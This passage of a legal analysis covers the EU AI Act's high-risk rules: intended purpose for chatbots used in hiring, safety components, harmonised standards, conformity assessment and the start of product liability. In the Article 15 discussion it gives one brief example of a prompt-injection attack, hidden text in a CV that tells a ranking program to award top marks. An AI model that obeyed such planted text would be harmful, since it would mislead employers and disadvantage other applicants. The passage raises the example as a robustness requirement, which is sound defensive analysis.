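| Include a ready-made template for ranking CVs | Intended use | The chatbot company |
| Promise help with "any task at work" and exclude hiring only in the terms of service | Probably intended use, under paragraph 12 | The chatbot company |
| Exclude hiring decisions clearly and consistently | Misuse | The employer, if it has modified the purpose |

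The template is enough to establish the intended purpose under Article 3(12) alone. The "any task" case depends on paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, and the company could challenge that reading in court. In both cases, Article 9 requires the company to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse of its hiring tool. For example, some recruiters will accept the top ten without opening the other 190 applications, or ask the chatbot to guess a candidate's personality from a photo. The company would not have to foresee that a theatre might use the rankings to cast a play.

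If the company has consistently excluded hiring, it oddly has no duty under Article 9 to reduce misuse by employers, even though it can easily foresee that they will ignore the exclusion and its usage data may show thousands of them doing so. Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and the exclusion has kept the chatbot out of that category. An authority might argue that a company that knowingly profits from hiring use has not really excluded it. Paragraph 12 gives little support for that argument, because its test is what the provider has written and how the provider presents the product.

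If the employer makes the chatbot a regular part of its recruitment, it has probably changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider under Article 25. It would then have to document how the system was developed and test it for bias, and the chatbot company need not help because it has ruled out such a change. The employer can hardly comply on its own, so its realistic choices are to buy a tool made for recruitment or to stop ranking people with the chatbot. It would be a stretch, though, to say that a manager who once asks for a summary of a single CV has given the chatbot a new purpose.

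An employer that tells the chatbot to reject applicants with foreign names breaks discrimination law, whatever the chatbot's intended purpose. If the employer uploads videos of interviews and asks which candidates seemed nervous, it probably breaks the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace. On the Commission's view, as Wilson Sonsini describes it, the chatbot company should have guarded against a prohibited use of this kind if it was reasonably foreseeable, even if the company's brochures never mentioned hiring.

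A rule modelled on the 2026 ban would make the company's marketing irrelevant for ordinary CV ranking too. Anyone can repeatedly get the chatbot to rank CVs, so the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the company would need safeguards that reliably prevent it. These would be hard to design, because an applicant who asks which of two CV drafts is stronger makes much the same request as a recruiter comparing two people. The rule would also be stricter than lawmakers wanted for recruitment, where they allow AI to rank applicants if its provider meets the high-risk requirements.

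## AI as a "safety component"

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI built into lifts, toys or other products with their own safety laws is normally high-risk only if it is a "safety component". A part can qualify because of its purpose or because of the harm it could do when it fails. So it is harder for companies that put AI in these products to stay outside the high-risk rules by describing the product carefully, as chatbot companies often can.

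An AI system that is itself a regulated product, such as diagnostic software sold as a medical device, does not have to be a safety component to fall under Article 6(1). In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission applies the article equally to AI supplied as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

### The two tests in Article 3(14)

The original Article 3(14) covered any component of a product or AI system that "fulfils a safety function" or "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety of persons or ...". The word "or" means that a component needs to meet only one of these tests. The European Union's 2026 amendment kept this wording and added that a component has a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to the health and safety of persons or property.

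Whether an AI system has a safety function depends on the provider's intended purpose for it. The Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting worn parts that could hurt someone, preventing a machine from starting when it behaves abnormally, and bringing it to a safe stop. Supervising another safety component also counts, so an AI system that only monitors a lift's conventional brake controller has a safety function.

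Under the old wording, a court could have considered what a part did for safety, whatever it was intended to do. Suppose a gas oven has a camera that recognises dishes and sets the temperature. The camera also turns the burner down when smoke blocks its view, because it can no longer detect the food. This protects people, but it is not a safety function under the new wording because the provider did not intend it to be one.

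The dangerous-failure test depends on the consequences of failure, so the main evidence is the system's design and the ways it can fail. The European Commission counts wrong outputs, delays and gradual loss of accuracy as failures, as well as complete breakdowns. The cause may be a programming error or an unforeseen input. A purely theoretical possibility of failure is not enough, but neither the Act nor the draft gives a minimum probability.

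The Commission also describes endangerment as "an increase in hazard". Safety engineers would usually call this an increase in risk, since gas is a hazard even in a boiler with no faults.

### Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b)

The 2026 amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) provides that, "notwithstanding" this exclusion, an AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

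Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) have opposite effects. A company that uses AI only to shorten waiting times for a lift can rely on Article 6(1a). If the same AI controls the doors and a fault could crush a passenger's hand, Article 6(1b) applies. The word "notwithstanding" gives Article 6(1b) priority.

Article 6(1a) therefore excludes very little. An AI system that has nothing to do with safety and is harmless when it fails already falls outside the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). Article 6(1a) is still useful to a company whose AI recommends songs or washing programmes, because the company can use it to justify its classification in a few lines.

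Article 6(1a) might change the result only for damage to property. Suppose an AI system optimises the gas heating in an unstaffed warehouse, and a fault could set fire to the stock. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". The provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes its system as mere performance optimisation and that Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion.

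This argument would probably fail. Controlling a burner that can start a fire is hardly a "non-safety related" aspect of optimisation, recital 7 of the amendment refers to AI that could harm "persons or property", and a warehouse fire also endangers firefighters. But lawmakers could have avoided the argument by repeating the words "or property" from the definition.

The new Article 3(14) has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new paragraphs of Article 6 will apply only when the high-risk rules do, in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2028 for regulated products.

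### The requirement of a third-party assessment

Lifts clearly meet the other condition in Article 6(1), that the product must undergo a third-party assessment. Toys and some machines are less clear cases, because their manufacturers may be able to assess the product themselves without a notified body (internal control). The law often allows this only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

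In the European Commission's view, a manufacturer's choice of procedure does not change its AI's risk class. Many businesses had assumed that choosing internal control kept their AI out of the high-risk category, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). For the Commission, the class depends on whether the law subjects the product to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale. Internal control counts as such scrutiny when the manufacturer must apply harmonised standards in order to use it.

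Osborne Clarke consider this broader than a plain reading of the Act. They have a point about the wording, since a product is not obviously "required" to have a third-party assessment if its manufacturer can lawfully avoid a notified body.

However, the amended Article 43(3) supports the Commission's view. It lets manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI keep using internal control where the sector's law offers it. That permission would be pointless if choosing internal control made the AI no longer high-risk. The new Toy Safety Regulation contains a recital to the same effect.

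A toy company may therefore assess a high-risk AI component itself, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight (Article 43(3)).

Those standards do not exist yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. It covers quality management, which is a separate duty. Unless more standards or substitute specifications arrive before August 2028, a toy company with high-risk AI will need a notified body.

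The third new paragraph, Article 6(1c), narrows the condition for products with a radio. Some of these products need a third-party assessment only because they might use the radio spectrum badly or interfere with other devices. That assessment no longer counts towards high-risk status, unless the interference could affect health and safety, for example by disturbing a pacemaker.

### The examples in the draft guidelines

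The Commission published the draft guidelines after negotiators agreed on the amendment but before its adoption on 8 July. It had apparently not finalised them by early December. The draft quotes the old Article 3(14) and does not discuss the three new paragraphs. But its explanation of a safety function is almost identical to recital 7 of the amendment, so most of the examples should remain valid.

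| AI system | Purpose | Possible result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Save energy | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Yes, if the appliance's design allows such a failure |
| Smart thermostat | Comfort and lower bills | Discomfort or higher bills | Normally no |
| Lift door control | Efficient operation | The doors injure a passenger | Yes |
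| Lane assistance in a car | A better driving experience | The car steers into a collision | Yes |
| Camera system in a robot cell | Slow or stop the robot when a person is present | The robot hits the person | Yes |
| Music recommender in a connected toy | Entertainment | An unwelcome song | No |

Only the camera system has a safety function. The lift doors and the lane assistance qualify as safety components because of what could happen if they fail, however their providers market them. A carmaker can call lane assistance a comfort feature, but it still qualifies because a failure could steer the car into oncoming traffic.

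The maker of the gas appliance would do better to change the design. Suppose the optimiser would produce dangerous carbon monoxide in 1 appliance in 100,000 over its lifetime. The maker adds an independent sensor that should then shut off the gas, but fails 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both will occur in 1 appliance in 100 million. The maker could then argue that the danger from the optimiser is only theoretical.

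The Commission does not explicitly say whether an assessor should count such backups. Its wording suggests that they should count, because the optimiser qualifies only if the product "is designed in a way" that a failure could cause harm. Counting them would give companies a good reason to limit what a faulty AI system can do. But a backup that uses AI would be a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent injury.

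Whether a thermostat is a safety component can depend on who uses it. The European Commission accepts that it is one if its failure could cause more than discomfort, and adds in a footnote that children and vulnerable users matter here. If a thermostat stops heating a flat on a January night, a young couple can put on jumpers, but an 85-year-old who lives alone could develop hypothermia. A company that sells thermostats to the general public has older customers, so it cannot assume that a cold home is harmless.

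Even that thermostat might not be high-risk. In the Commission's example, it comes under the Radio Equipment Directive, which lets manufacturers assess ordinary safety risks themselves even if they don't apply harmonised standards. If the only compulsory third-party check concerns radio spectrum, Article 6(1c) excludes it. The thermostat would then be a safety component in a product that does not meet the other condition for being high-risk.

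The music recommender is the easiest case, as long as it only chooses songs. If the same AI also set the volume and nothing else limited how loud it could get, a fault could damage a child's hearing.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to the lift door control, but not to the lane assistance or the robot cell, because the laws on cars and machinery are in Section B of Annex I.

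### Why lawmakers changed the definition

Lawmakers explained in recital 7 of the amendment that the old definition was not clear enough for providers to apply, and that it risked classifying AI systems as high-risk when their actual risk did not justify it. According to the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically face high-risk duties if a failure poses no danger. Parliament adopted the whole amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

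The main argument for narrowing the term "safety component" is cost. Full risk management and documentation for an AI system that selects a washing programme would make nobody safer. A cautious company that could not tell whether its system was covered might pay for it anyway, or leave out a useful feature. Notified bodies also have limited time, which they would do better to spend on brakes and surgical robots.

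One argument against this approach is that the provider classifies its own system. It must predict the effects of a failure before the product goes on sale, and AI systems often fail in ways their developers did not expect. If the provider wrongly concludes that failures are harmless, it does not have to carry out the risk management under Article 9 that might have revealed the mistake. It also does not have to register its conclusion, unlike the provider of an exempt system under Annex III, so an authority may learn of the decision only after an accident.

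Labels such as "user assistance" can also be misleading. Many drivers rely on lane assistance to keep them safe, whatever the carmaker calls it. Updates may also add new functions to a feature that was harmless at first, so that it is no longer "solely" for convenience.

Under Article 6(1b), a dangerous system remains covered whatever its label, which in principle answers most of these objections. The change is also smaller than recital 7 suggests, because the Commission had reached nearly the same exclusions under the old definition. The product's own safety law still applies, so a toy company must consider whether the toy could hurt a child even if no part of it is high-risk AI. The objection about self-classification is harder to answer, because a provider that has misjudged how its system fails will also misapply Article 6(1b).

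### What happened to machinery

The amendment went further for machinery, moving the whole Machinery Regulation to Section B. This was a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

Lawmakers wanted to stop two laws from regulating the same machine. Under the old arrangement, the manufacturer of a robot with high-risk AI would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Under the new one, the manufacturer's AI requirements will be in the Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by lawmakers.

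The Commission has limited freedom over the content of the new requirements. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. A robot manufacturer's duties should therefore be similar to a lift company's, although they will be in a different law.

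If the Commission misses its August 2028 deadline, the AI Act's own requirements will not fill the gap, because hardly any of them apply to products in Section B. Machines would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can get a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation by following the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out that manufacturers cannot postpone their risk assessments to wait for standards. They must work from current technical standards, and they should also consider the state of science and technology to reduce their exposure to liability claims.

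### The Machinery Regulation's own definition

The Machinery Regulation has its own, narrower definition of a safety component. It covers a physical or digital component, including software, that meets all of these conditions:

- Its designer intends it to perform a safety function.
- A company sells it separately from the machine.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place.

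Under the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it serves a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Machinery Regulation requires both a safety function and danger from failure, counts only danger to people, and covers only parts sold separately. A camera system that a robot manufacturer builds into its own robot cell is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. If another company sells the same system as an accessory, it can be a safety component under both.

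The European Commission treats the AI Act's definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) as independent, so only that definition matters in deciding whether AI is high-risk. This still holds after the move to Section B, because the amendment requires the Commission to write rules for AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. As a result, "safety component" will have two meanings within the Machinery Regulation, and manufacturers will have to check which one a given rule uses.

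### Safety components in critical infrastructure

Annex III also uses the term, listing AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems can be high-risk even if they are not part of a product that requires third-party assessment. Osborne Clarke note that, under the draft guidelines, the deployer must be a "critical entity", meaning an operator that a member state has identified as essential under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

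Recital 55 of the AI Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. This description resembles the machinery definition but fits poorly with Article 3(14).

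Suppose an electricity company uses AI to balance supply and demand, and a serious error could cut power to a city, including to people who depend on medical equipment at home. The AI is a safety component under Article 3(14), because its failure endangers people. Recital 55 suggests otherwise, because the network cannot run without this function, but a recital cannot override an article, and the new Article 6(1b) strengthens the conclusion that the AI is a safety component. The company's best reply is that Annex III covers only systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and it intended its system for balancing. If a court accepted that argument, the dangerous-failure test would have very little effect in Annex III.

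The treatment of cybersecurity also differs between critical infrastructure and regulated products. Recital 55 excludes components of critical infrastructure whose only purpose is cybersecurity. For regulated products, the Commission would include such a component if its failure could endanger people. Software that keeps hackers out of a lift's controls may therefore be a safety component even though software that does the same for a water company may not be.

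### A filter that blocks dangerous answers

Article 3(14) covers components of an AI system as well as components of a product, so it could apply to the safeguards in a chatbot. An example would be a separate AI program that reads every answer before the user sees it and blocks encouragement to self-harm or instructions for making poison.

A filter meant to prevent harm to people's health easily passes the safety-function test. A filter that only removes swear words, or answers that might embarrass the company, does not pass, because the European Commission does not count reputational harm. Article 6(1a) does not exclude a filter that does both, because part of its use is related to safety.

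The dangerous-failure test is harder to apply. The Commission counts failures that let a product remain in an unsafe state. The company could argue that the danger comes from the model, and that a missed answer leaves the user no worse off than an unfiltered chatbot would. But the same argument would excuse an AI system that misses a fault in a lift's brakes. It is better to compare the chatbot whose filter failed with the chatbot as designed, with a working filter.

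The definition is harder to apply if the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests instead of adding a filter. The refusals then come from the same weights as every other answer, so nobody can identify a separate part that produces them. If a lawyer treated the whole model as the safety component, almost every function of the chatbot would be part of that component. The definition works best for safeguards that an engineer can test and replace separately.

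Even a separate filter would not be high-risk under Article 6(1) just because it is a safety component. The product it belongs to must also be covered by a law listed in Annex I and be required to undergo a third-party assessment under such a law. An ordinary chatbot meets neither condition, because it is not a toy, a lift, a medical device or anything else those laws cover. The General Product Safety Regulation, which the Commission reads as covering consumer chatbots, is not in Annex I.

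The result can change if the company uses the same filter elsewhere. In a talking doll, the filter would be a safety component of a toy, and it would be high-risk if the toy rules required a third-party assessment of that doll. If an electricity company's engineers used an AI assistant, a filter that stopped the assistant from sending dangerous commands to the grid could be high-risk under Annex III without any such assessment.

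Dividing the product into modules would not help these companies. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that under the draft guidelines, authorities may treat interconnected AI systems as a single system. By the same approach, if a chatbot is high-risk for another reason, such as ranking job applicants, its provider would have to include the filter in the assessment of the whole system.

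## How safety is demonstrated: standards, conformity assessment and CE marking

Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must show that the system conforms to the AI Act, meaning that it meets the Act's requirements. Conformity is evidence of safety, and often good evidence, but a product can conform and still be dangerous, because the requirements may omit a hazard that nobody foresaw or the assessor may overlook a fault. A product can also fail to conform without being dangerous, as when a teddy bear lacks its manufacturer's postal address.

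A company can also deceive the assessor. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that sold CE-marked breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company was filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the implants, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The Medical Devices Regulation, which replaced the law in that case, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

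### What a high-risk system must conform to

Besides risk management under Article 9, the AI Act sets six requirements for the system itself. For a program that ranks job applicants, they work as follows.

- **Data (Article 10).** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If the provider trains the program on past hiring decisions, it must examine them for bias.
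- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** Before the sale, the provider must write a file that explains how the program works and how it meets the requirements.
- **Logs (Article 12).** The program must record events automatically, so that an investigator can trace what happened when it rejected someone.
- **Information for deployers (Article 13).** The instructions must tell employers how accurate the program is and when it is likely to go wrong.
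- **Human oversight (Article 14).** A recruiter must be able to understand the program's limits, overrule it and stop it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The program must perform consistently and resist attacks, such as hidden text in a CV that tells it to give the applicant top marks.

Few of these requirements set a numerical threshold. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider has to work out what level is appropriate for a system that ranks warehouse staff or surgeons.

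Article 17 sets requirements for the company rather than the AI system. The provider must have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incidents, with named people responsible for them. A provider that releases an update every week needs these procedures because an outsider cannot examine every version, although following them carefully does not guarantee a good program.

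### Modules A to H

Decision 768/2008/EC, the template for EU product laws, contains eight assessment procedures called modules. Lawmakers choose from them for each kind of product.

| Module | What the notified body checks |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing, because the manufacturer checks design and production itself |
| B | The design, usually with a specimen of the product (the "type") |
| C | Nothing, because the manufacturer makes sure its products match the approved type |
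| D | The quality system for production and final testing |
| E | The quality system for final inspection and testing only |
| F | The finished products, either every one or a statistical sample |
| G | A single product, including its design |
| H | The quality system for design, production and testing |

Module B covers only the design, so a manufacturer combines it with C, D, E or F. Stricter versions of A and C add product tests under outside supervision, and H1 adds a design examination to module H.

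Modules C to F mostly deal with faults that arise in production, such as a bad weld in a lift frame. Software has few faults of that kind, since every copy of a version is the same. The AI Act therefore has only two procedures of its own. Internal control, in Annex VI, resembles module A. The procedure in Annex VII resembles module H1, in which a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation.

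Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including employment and education, providers use internal control, without a notified body. In the other, biometrics, a provider needs a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements. Under Annex VII, the notified body can inspect the training data and run its own tests. If nothing else is enough to establish conformity, the body can ask for access to the trained model.

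### A medical device from design to CE marking

Suppose a company develops software that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays for emergency doctors, and plans to sell it from late 2028. The Medical Devices Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. This software probably belongs in class IIb, because a patient with a missed fracture may later need surgery. A notified body must assess class IIb devices, so the software is also high-risk under the AI Act.

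The company starts by writing down the software's intended purpose and the ways it could hurt someone. The software might miss a fracture, or mark a healthy bone as broken so that the patient wears an unnecessary cast. The company decides in advance that the software must find at least 95% of fractures. It collects X-rays from hospitals like those it hopes to sell to, and keeps some out of training to use in the final test.

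In that test the software finds 960 of 1,000 fractures, or 96%, and passes. But only 50 of the fractures are in children, and it finds 45 of those, or 90%. With so few cases, the true rate for children could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The company can collect more X-rays of children, which takes time, or limit the intended purpose to adults. Emergency doctors in a hurry would predictably use the software on children anyway, so a line in the manual would be a weak safeguard. It would be better for the software to check the patient's age before showing a result.

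Medical device law also requires a clinical evaluation, which must show that the software works for its medical purpose and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act has no equivalent for hiring programs.

The notified body then audits the company's quality system and examines the technical file, including the clinical evaluation. For class IIb devices it may examine one representative of each group of similar devices, but this company has only one product. The same assessment covers the AI Act's requirements. If the company meets the requirements, the notified body issues its certificates. The company signs a single declaration of conformity for both laws, adds the CE marking with the notified body's four-digit number, registers the device and starts selling it.

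The notified body returns for an audit at least once a year, and the company must tell it about plans for substantial changes. The company also collects data from hospitals. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, the software may start to miss more fractures, even though it hasn't changed since it passed the test.

### The state of the AI standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write standards for AI. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Only one of the published documents gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The table lists the main standards for high-risk systems. "EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft. In the enquiry stage, national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft.

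| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited in the Official Journal 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026, publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
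| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Working draft in early 2026, unfinished in October |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets (Article 10) | Working draft in early 2026, unfinished in October |
| prEN 18283 | Bias (Article 10) | Working draft in early 2026, unfinished in October |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The dates for the three drafts in enquiry come from iTeh Standards' June 2026 catalogue entries, *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The rest of the table combines Nannini and colleagues' account of early 2026 with the European Parliamentary Research Service's October update. In January, prEN 18229-1 also covered transparency and human oversight, but the catalogue now lists it as a standard on logging.

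The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the AI Act. Because the committee missed both of its 2025 deadlines, no standard would have given any provider a presumption of conformity on 2 August 2026, the original start date for the Annex III rules. Companies could still have complied, but each would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data meant. The European Union postponed the rules in the 2026 amendment and acknowledged there that the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

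The new dates leave little time for further delay. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after it was adopted. If it is equally quick with the others, it will cite the risk management standard around the start of July 2027 and the logging standard around the start of September. Providers of hiring tools would then have five months to apply the first and three months to apply the second before their duties begin on 2 December 2027. If both standards were delayed by another six months, neither would be cited by that date.

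CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to catch up. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC explained that a draft that passes the enquiry can skip the formal vote that normally follows. Comments from the enquiry then can't be addressed until the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that the shorter procedure applies to the six most delayed drafts, which CEN-CENELEC had hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

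According to the law firm CMS, several members of the committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. For example, a national body might point out during the enquiry that the cybersecurity draft does not cover a known kind of attack, and the committee could still publish the standard with that gap. Unless the Commission noticed the gap and refused to cite the standard, providers that followed it would get a presumption of conformity.

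A presumption of conformity also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows EN 18286 can presume that its quality management system meets Article 17, but not that its hiring program is accurate.

### What a risk management standard can specify

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires the provider to have a risk management policy, competent staff, a plan and a file of records. The provider must identify hazards and work out how each could lead to harm, write a test plan, reduce the risks in a set order of priority, and evaluate the risks that remain. According to Nannini and colleagues, providers must consider how autonomous a system is and how much it adapts during use.

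The draft standard also settles whether reasonably foreseeable misuse includes deliberate misuse, which the AI Act leaves open. A note to the draft's definition states that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", so a provider that follows the standard can hardly ignore predictable abuse just because it is deliberate.

The draft does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so providers must establish objective criteria themselves. Two companies with similar hiring programs could both follow the standard even if one accepted a 2% difference in selection rates between equally qualified men and women and the other accepted 8%. Each would have to justify its figure, and a market surveillance authority could reject either.

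The draft standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, which is normal for a standard that covers every kind of product in a field. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, leaves it to the manufacturer in almost the same words. No single number could suit both a fracture detector and a program that marks exams. But medical device companies also have standards for particular products, a long record of accidents and usually a notified body that questions their choices. The provider of a hiring program has much less to guide its choice. An annex to the draft discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

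### Products that conform and are still dangerous

Lawmakers expected that some products would meet the relevant standards and still be dangerous. If a toaster meets every limit in its standard but sets fire to curtains in a way the committee that wrote the standard never considered, an authority can still order a recall under Article 7(3) of the General Product Safety Regulation.

Article 82 of the AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. If a market surveillance authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company to remove that risk within a set time. The provider has to correct every affected system on the EU market, and the member state must inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

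In the fracture example, an authority could use Article 82 to make the company fix its software for the new scanner, even if nobody had broken a rule. But the authority has to learn of the problem first. Hospitals often discover missed fractures when patients come back in pain, while a rejected job applicant usually has no comparable way to find out that a program was wrong.

If a standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements, any member state or the European Parliament can object formally. The Commission can then withdraw or restrict the standard's reference in the Official Journal, which removes some or all of the presumption of conformity for every company that relies on the standard.

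### Private committees and public values

Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton" because it depends on technical standards. They put "technical" in quotation marks when they describe how the committee develops these standards, and they are right to, because the standards involve questions that are not purely technical. For example, whether data on job applicants are "sufficiently representative" is partly a question about fairness, which a statistician has no special authority to answer. Courts could correct a bad answer, but few such cases are likely to reach them.

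Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry, the group objected that JTC 21's membership and minutes were not public and that big technology companies prevailed. When the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials replied that they had no documents showing them.

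The European Commission (2025) had also told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards. The Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, partly because the Commission monitors how they are made. The Commission replied that it accepted its duty to monitor the process closely and check final drafts against the law, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts.

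The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and accepting that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. Civil society has some presence on the committee. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

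The Commission's review protects against a standard that contradicts the Act. It helps less where the Act is vague, because a word like "appropriate" may allow several answers, and the committee chooses among them. The committee has declined to decide the largest value question, which is how much risk is acceptable. That answers part of the criticism, but it leaves the decision to the provider, a private body with a more direct interest in the result than the committee has.

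### Self-assessment

For most Annex III systems, the provider itself sets the criteria for acceptable risk, designs the tests, judges the results and signs the declaration of conformity. A provider under pressure to release its product has a reason to be lenient.

Lawmakers defended this choice in recital 125 of the AI Act, reasoning that product certifiers had little experience with the risks involved and that their role should be limited "at least in an initial phase". A certifier who knows lifts may not know how to assess a program that scores welfare claims, and its certificate could create false confidence. The implant scandal shows that an outside check can fail even in an established field. Authorities can still demand the technical file from a provider that assesses its own system, and a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for larger companies,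 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

Self-assessment works well for toasters because the standards contain measurable limits. If a manufacturer claims that the handle stays below a certain temperature, any laboratory can check the claim in an afternoon. An authority that doubts a provider's assessment of an AI hiring program has to question the provider's choice of data, definition of a good candidate and pass mark. Few authorities will have the staff to do that often.

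A complete set of harmonised standards would reduce outside assessment of biometric systems, because it would let providers avoid the notified body they now need. More standards will not increase outside assessment of other AI systems either.

### Immature tests

A standard can require a provider to test its system, but many properties of AI have no agreed test. Engineers can measure how many fractures a program finds. They have no comparable measure of whether a recruiter can effectively oversee a program that ranks 500 applicants in a second, or whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions in a situation the testers did not think of.

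Nannini and colleagues write that security researchers have now classified many of the attacks on AI agents, but that this work came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard and was not reflected in the January 2026 drafts. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

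The committee would argue that a standard about process does not depend on any particular test, because a provider must take account of the state of the art and so has to adopt better tests as they appear. JTC 21 is also working on standards for evaluating language and computer vision systems. Regulating process is a reasonable approach to a young technology, but an early declaration of conformity may show little more than that the provider followed a sensible procedure with the tests available at the time.

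Research on medical AI suggests that many products have carried a CE marking without published peer-reviewed evidence. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked AI products from 54 companies and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 products had published evidence that went beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy to matters such as the effect on doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. About half of the 237 papers they found were independent of the companies. A later survey by members of the same team found published evidence for about two-thirds of products, up from 36% in the 2021 paper.

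The study did not examine the conformity assessments, and many of the products had entered the market under the older, less strict medical device rules. A product without published studies may still be safe, and its manufacturer may have shown good unpublished results to a notified body. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the software usually cannot check those results.

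## Unsafe and defective: what liability law adds after harm

Safety rules apply before a sale, and an authority can enforce them even if no product has hurt anyone. Product liability law applies after an injury and lets the injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer if the product was "defective". The AI Act has no liability rules, as Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) notes in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, so people injured by AI depend on more general laws.

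A safety assessment normally covers a whole product line, whereas a liability claim concerns the item that hurt someone. Suppose a factory sells a million glass bottles, and one with an invisible flaw explodes in a customer's hand. A one-in-a-million chance of a cut is a low risk, so an authority would have little reason to call the bottles dangerous. The flawed bottle was still defective, and the factory has to pay even if it inspected every bottle carefully. Lawyers call this strict or no-fault liability.

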